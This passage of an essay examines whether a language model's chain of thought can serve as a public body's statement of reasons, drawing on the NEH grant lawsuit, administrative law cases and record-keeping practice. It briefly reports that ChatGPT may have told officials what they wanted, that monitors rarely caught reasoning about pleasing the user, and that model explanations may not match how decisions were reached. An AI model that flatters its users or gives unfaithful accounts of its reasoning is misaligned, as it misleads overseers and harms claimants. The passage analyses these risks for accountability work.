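In the lawsuit over the Trump administration's cancellation of humanities grants, the government first gave the court 27 documents as the full record of the decision, none of which revealed the use of AI. After the court ordered it to complete the record, it produced about 3,700 more. These included ChatGPT's rationales, but emails and sworn testimony showed who had made the decisions. The NEH's acting chairman, whose name was on the cancellation letters, had written to DOGE that "it's your decision". He testified that he hadn't known anyone used ChatGPT. The judge rejected the government's argument that ChatGPT, not the government, was responsible for any discrimination in the classification, according to WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026).

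The judge suspected that ChatGPT had guessed what its users wanted and supplied it. ChatGPT's one-line answers could not show whether the judge was right, and a full chain of thought might not have either, since monitors scored very low when OpenAI tested whether they could detect reasoning about pleasing the user.

The court ordered the government to withdraw the grant cancellations but did not require it to pay the grants immediately, according to the Authors Guild (2026), one of the plaintiffs. The court based its ruling on free speech, equal protection and DOGE's lack of authority, so it did not decide whether a public body may use reasons written by AI.

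An inquiry also has to find out what the officials saw. For most of the 2010s, the Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to flag possible fraud in childcare benefit claims, and it gave higher risk scores to families with characteristics such as dual nationality. Cofone recounts in *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning* that the officials who reviewed the flagged claims were not told why the system had assigned the scores. The authority wrongly accused more than 26,000 families. A stored explanation would not have helped these families if the reviewers never opened it, so the benefits office should log whether its officials open each reasoning record.

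Ferrari Zumbini (2026) points out in *AutAD Due Process New Problems New Solutions* that public bodies increasingly exercise discretion in advance, through the way they design their systems. An inquiry therefore needs the instructions given to the model, the names of those who approved them, the test results they had, and any warnings they received. Reasoning records can help show when a failure began. If they show that the model started misreading four-weekly payslips the day after the guidance changed, investigators know which change to examine.

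### Whether a chain of thought can be the statement of reasons

US courts do not let an agency defend a decision with reasons it thought of later. In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), the Supreme Court held that courts must judge an agency's order on the grounds "upon which the record discloses that its action was based". The Securities and Exchange Commission had relied on court precedents that didn't support its order, and it could not defend the order in court with a better argument. According to Brandes, the Supreme Court reaffirmed the rule in 2020 and explained that it makes agencies accountable and spares litigants from "chasing a moving target". An agency may still elaborate on its original reason. *Chenery Unmasked* argues that the rule is too categorical, because relying on later reasons is sometimes sensible.

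English law is somewhat more flexible. In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1996), the Court of Appeal held that a public body can use later evidence to clarify its reasons, but generally not to replace or contradict them. EU institutions must normally give their reasons together with the decision, and if they give none, they can't fix that by explaining the decision in court.

A chain of thought is attractive under these rules because the model writes it before the decision. Brandes argues that even an accurate record is a problem if it is written after the decision, because a reader can't distinguish it from a rationalisation. A stored, timestamped chain of thought at least avoids that objection.

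A reasoning record written early is not necessarily a true account of how the model reached its decision. In *Iterative Reasoning, Arbitrary Results*, Ping argues that US administrative law would require an AI tool that makes or supports decisions to reach conclusions that fit the evidence. Its explanations would have to be detailed enough for someone else to reproduce the result, and would have to match the process it actually followed. Ping thinks prompting models to reason step by step does not yet meet this standard. The cue tests on newer reasoning models also give reason to doubt that their explanations match the process they followed.

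A rationale that predates an official decision may not record the reasoning behind it. ChatGPT produced its rationales for the humanities grants before the government sent the cancellation letters. But it was prompted to answer yes or no first and explain second, so unless it had done hidden reasoning before answering, each explanation justified an answer it had already given.

The model also produces the chain of thought, while the legal duty falls on the public body. In *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case that Pasquale discusses, a minister had to consider people's objections to a building project but relied on a summary of them. The court held that assistants could help him find the facts and arguments, but that he had to understand the objections himself and form his own view. The statute gave the duty to the minister personally, so the ruling doesn't automatically apply to a benefits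 official. However, an official who reads only the model's account of a claimant's letter is doing something similar.

Suppose the chain of thought gives three grounds for refusing a claim, and the official agrees with one, rejects another and doesn't notice the third. Sending the text to the claimant would misstate the official's reasons, even if it described the model's reasoning perfectly. Before the decision goes out, the office should have the official write or edit a short statement of the facts found, the evidence for them, the rule applied and the official's own grounds. Using a model to help with the wording does not necessarily make the statement inadequate. Pesch (2025), in *Potentials and Challenges of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, describes circumstances in which generated reasons can satisfy the duty to give reasons, and stresses that officials must be able to oversee the system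 effectively.

The office should store the chain of thought separately, as evidence of how the draft came about. If the official's statement gives thin evidence as the reason for the decision, but the chain of thought repeatedly mentions the claimant's surname, the claimant can use the chain of thought to challenge the statement. An office that discarded the chain of thought would avoid this embarrassment, but it would also lose the chance to find out whether the surname influenced the draft.

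### The case for resting accountability on something else

Some computer scientists and public lawyers would not rely on a model's reasoning at all. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that organisations making high-stakes decisions should use models simple enough to understand, instead of trying to explain opaque ones. An explanation that always matched an opaque model would be equivalent to it, so a simpler explanation must sometimes be wrong. One of her examples is a model that predicts whether a defendant will be rearrested, using three short rules about age, sex and past offences. It is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool used by US courts. Anyone who reads the rules can see that they use sex and can object to it.

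Her argument is strong for much of a benefits office's work. Ordinary software can apply a savings limit, and anyone can check the code. The office could use the language model only to extract figures from documents, have an official confirm them, and let a program calculate the entitlement. The argument is weaker for judging whether a medical letter is convincing, because nobody has a short set of rules for that. Simple rules can also be badly wrong. Australia's Robodebt scheme wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people, largely because it averaged their yearly income across fortnights. The method was easy to understand, but the government kept using it for years.

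Outcome testing, such as the reruns with changed surnames, works regardless of what the model discloses. But it covers only the factors that someone thinks to test, and it can't show a claimant which rule the office applied. Correct results are also not enough in law. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of human rights cases, puts appropriate reasoning ahead of predictive accuracy because courts' legitimacy depends on it.

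Pasquale goes furthest in defending reasons given by people. He argues that many decisions require an official who has engaged with the arguments, and that a model can only imitate this engagement. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that people appoint decision-makers whose judgment they trust, and expect the decisions to be theirs. Pasquale accepts full automation for simple, low-stakes matters, such as a fishing licence, if the applicant can appeal to a person. He also thinks it would be excessive to make a minister read 700 pages of submissions in full.

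This approach would be expensive, but not absurdly so. If officials spent half an hour writing reasons for each of the office's 50,000 monthly claims, the work would take 25,000 hours a month, or about 165 full-time staff. Writing reasons only for the 15,000 refusals would take about 50 staff. Checking that officials actually think about the claims would be harder. Pasquale cites the law professor Adam Samaha, who considered "thoughtfulness audits" but worried that rubber-stamping is hard to define and to verify.

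Stored records could help an auditor tell whether officials exercise their own judgment or just approve the model's drafts. If an official's letters match the drafts word for word in 98% of cases, and the official signs them after 40 seconds, the auditor has good evidence of rubber-stamping. Notes the official made before opening the draft are evidence of independent judgment. Chains of thought can also point the auditor to misread rules and unexpected factors, which an outcome test may miss. The office should therefore rely mainly on outcome tests to detect discrimination and on officials to give the reasons for its decisions, and use chains of thought to decide where to look.

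### What to store with each record

The chain of thought is of limited use without the material around it. For each claim, the office should keep:

- the documents and database results that the model received, as they stood when it drafted the decision
- the instructions and guidance in force, the model version and the settings
- the reasoning text exactly as received, with a note of whether it is raw text or a summary, and the number of reasoning tokens
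- the draft, any alert from the monitor, and what staff did about it
- the official's provisional note, changes to the draft, statement of reasons and time of signing

The office can protect these records with cryptographic hashes, which are short codes calculated from files. Altering a file changes its hash, so if the office sends each day's hashes to an outside auditor, it can't later rewrite a record without detection. A matching hash proves only that the text hasn't changed since that day, not that it was complete or true.

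Automatic checks on the contents have similar limits. Brandes made 164 variants of three invented decision records, each with a single defect. Format-checking software rejected every variant with a required field deleted and accepted all the rest. It also accepted a record whose main fields were empty. Of 25 real statements from online platforms about restricted content or accounts, he found that 18 had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule. These samples are small, and a language model did the initial coding of the real statements, but the results are a good reason to have people read some of the office's records.

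### How long to keep it

The AI Act's six-month minimum for logs will often be too short. A UK tribunal, for instance, can accept a late benefits appeal about 13 months after the notice the claimant is challenging, and a systematic fault may take years to emerge. The office should keep the full record until the last date for an appeal or legal claim, with some margin, and suspend deletion when someone appeals or reports a possible fault.

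Storage costs little, but data protection law forbids keeping personal data for longer than the purpose requires. One compromise is to keep a random 2% of records for longer, with names and other identifiers removed where possible. That would be 12,000 records a year. If a fault affected one decision in 1,000, about 12 of those records would contain it. An inquiry could establish that the fault existed, but it couldn't use those records to find the people harmed. To find them, the office needs to keep a basic list of decisions, with the model version and guidance used for each, for as long as it might have to correct those decisions.

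Reruns need separate planning, because the provider may retire a hosted model while the office still holds the records. The office can rerun a sample of claims when it decides them and store the results.

### Personal data and disclosure

A chain of thought may contain personal data that appears nowhere else in the file. It might include speculation that a claimant is hiding a partner, or an illness inferred from a list of medicines. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers are the candidate's personal data. The same reasoning very probably covers what a model writes about a claimant. Inferences about health need extra protection.

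The office should give only the people handling the case, its reviewers and its auditors access to the reasoning records, and log every time someone opens one. It should also prevent the model's guesses from being recorded as facts in the claimant's file. If a claimant shows that a remark about her is false, the office should attach a correction and keep the original text, because a tribunal may need to see what the model wrote. The office may also need to correct the decision.

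A claimant who asks for her personal data will usually be entitled to much of this text. The office may have to remove details about other people, such as a former partner or someone who reported her. If it withholds the supplier's trade secrets, the procedure from *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* lets a court or regulator decide what she may see. The office should enclose a short note saying that an official made the decision, whether the text is a summary, and how often the model left out factors that changed decisions in tests. Without that figure, she may assume that any factor missing from the text played no part.

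Freedom of information requests come from journalists, researchers and campaigners as well as claimants. In the UK, the law generally protects other people's personal data from such requests, so the office would rarely have to release individual records. It may well have to release its contracts, test results and error rates, unless an exemption such as commercial confidentiality applies. Routinely publishing the test results would let outsiders see whether a surname changes decisions without exposing any claimant's file. It would also put less pressure on the office and its supplier to make the reasoning look presentable.
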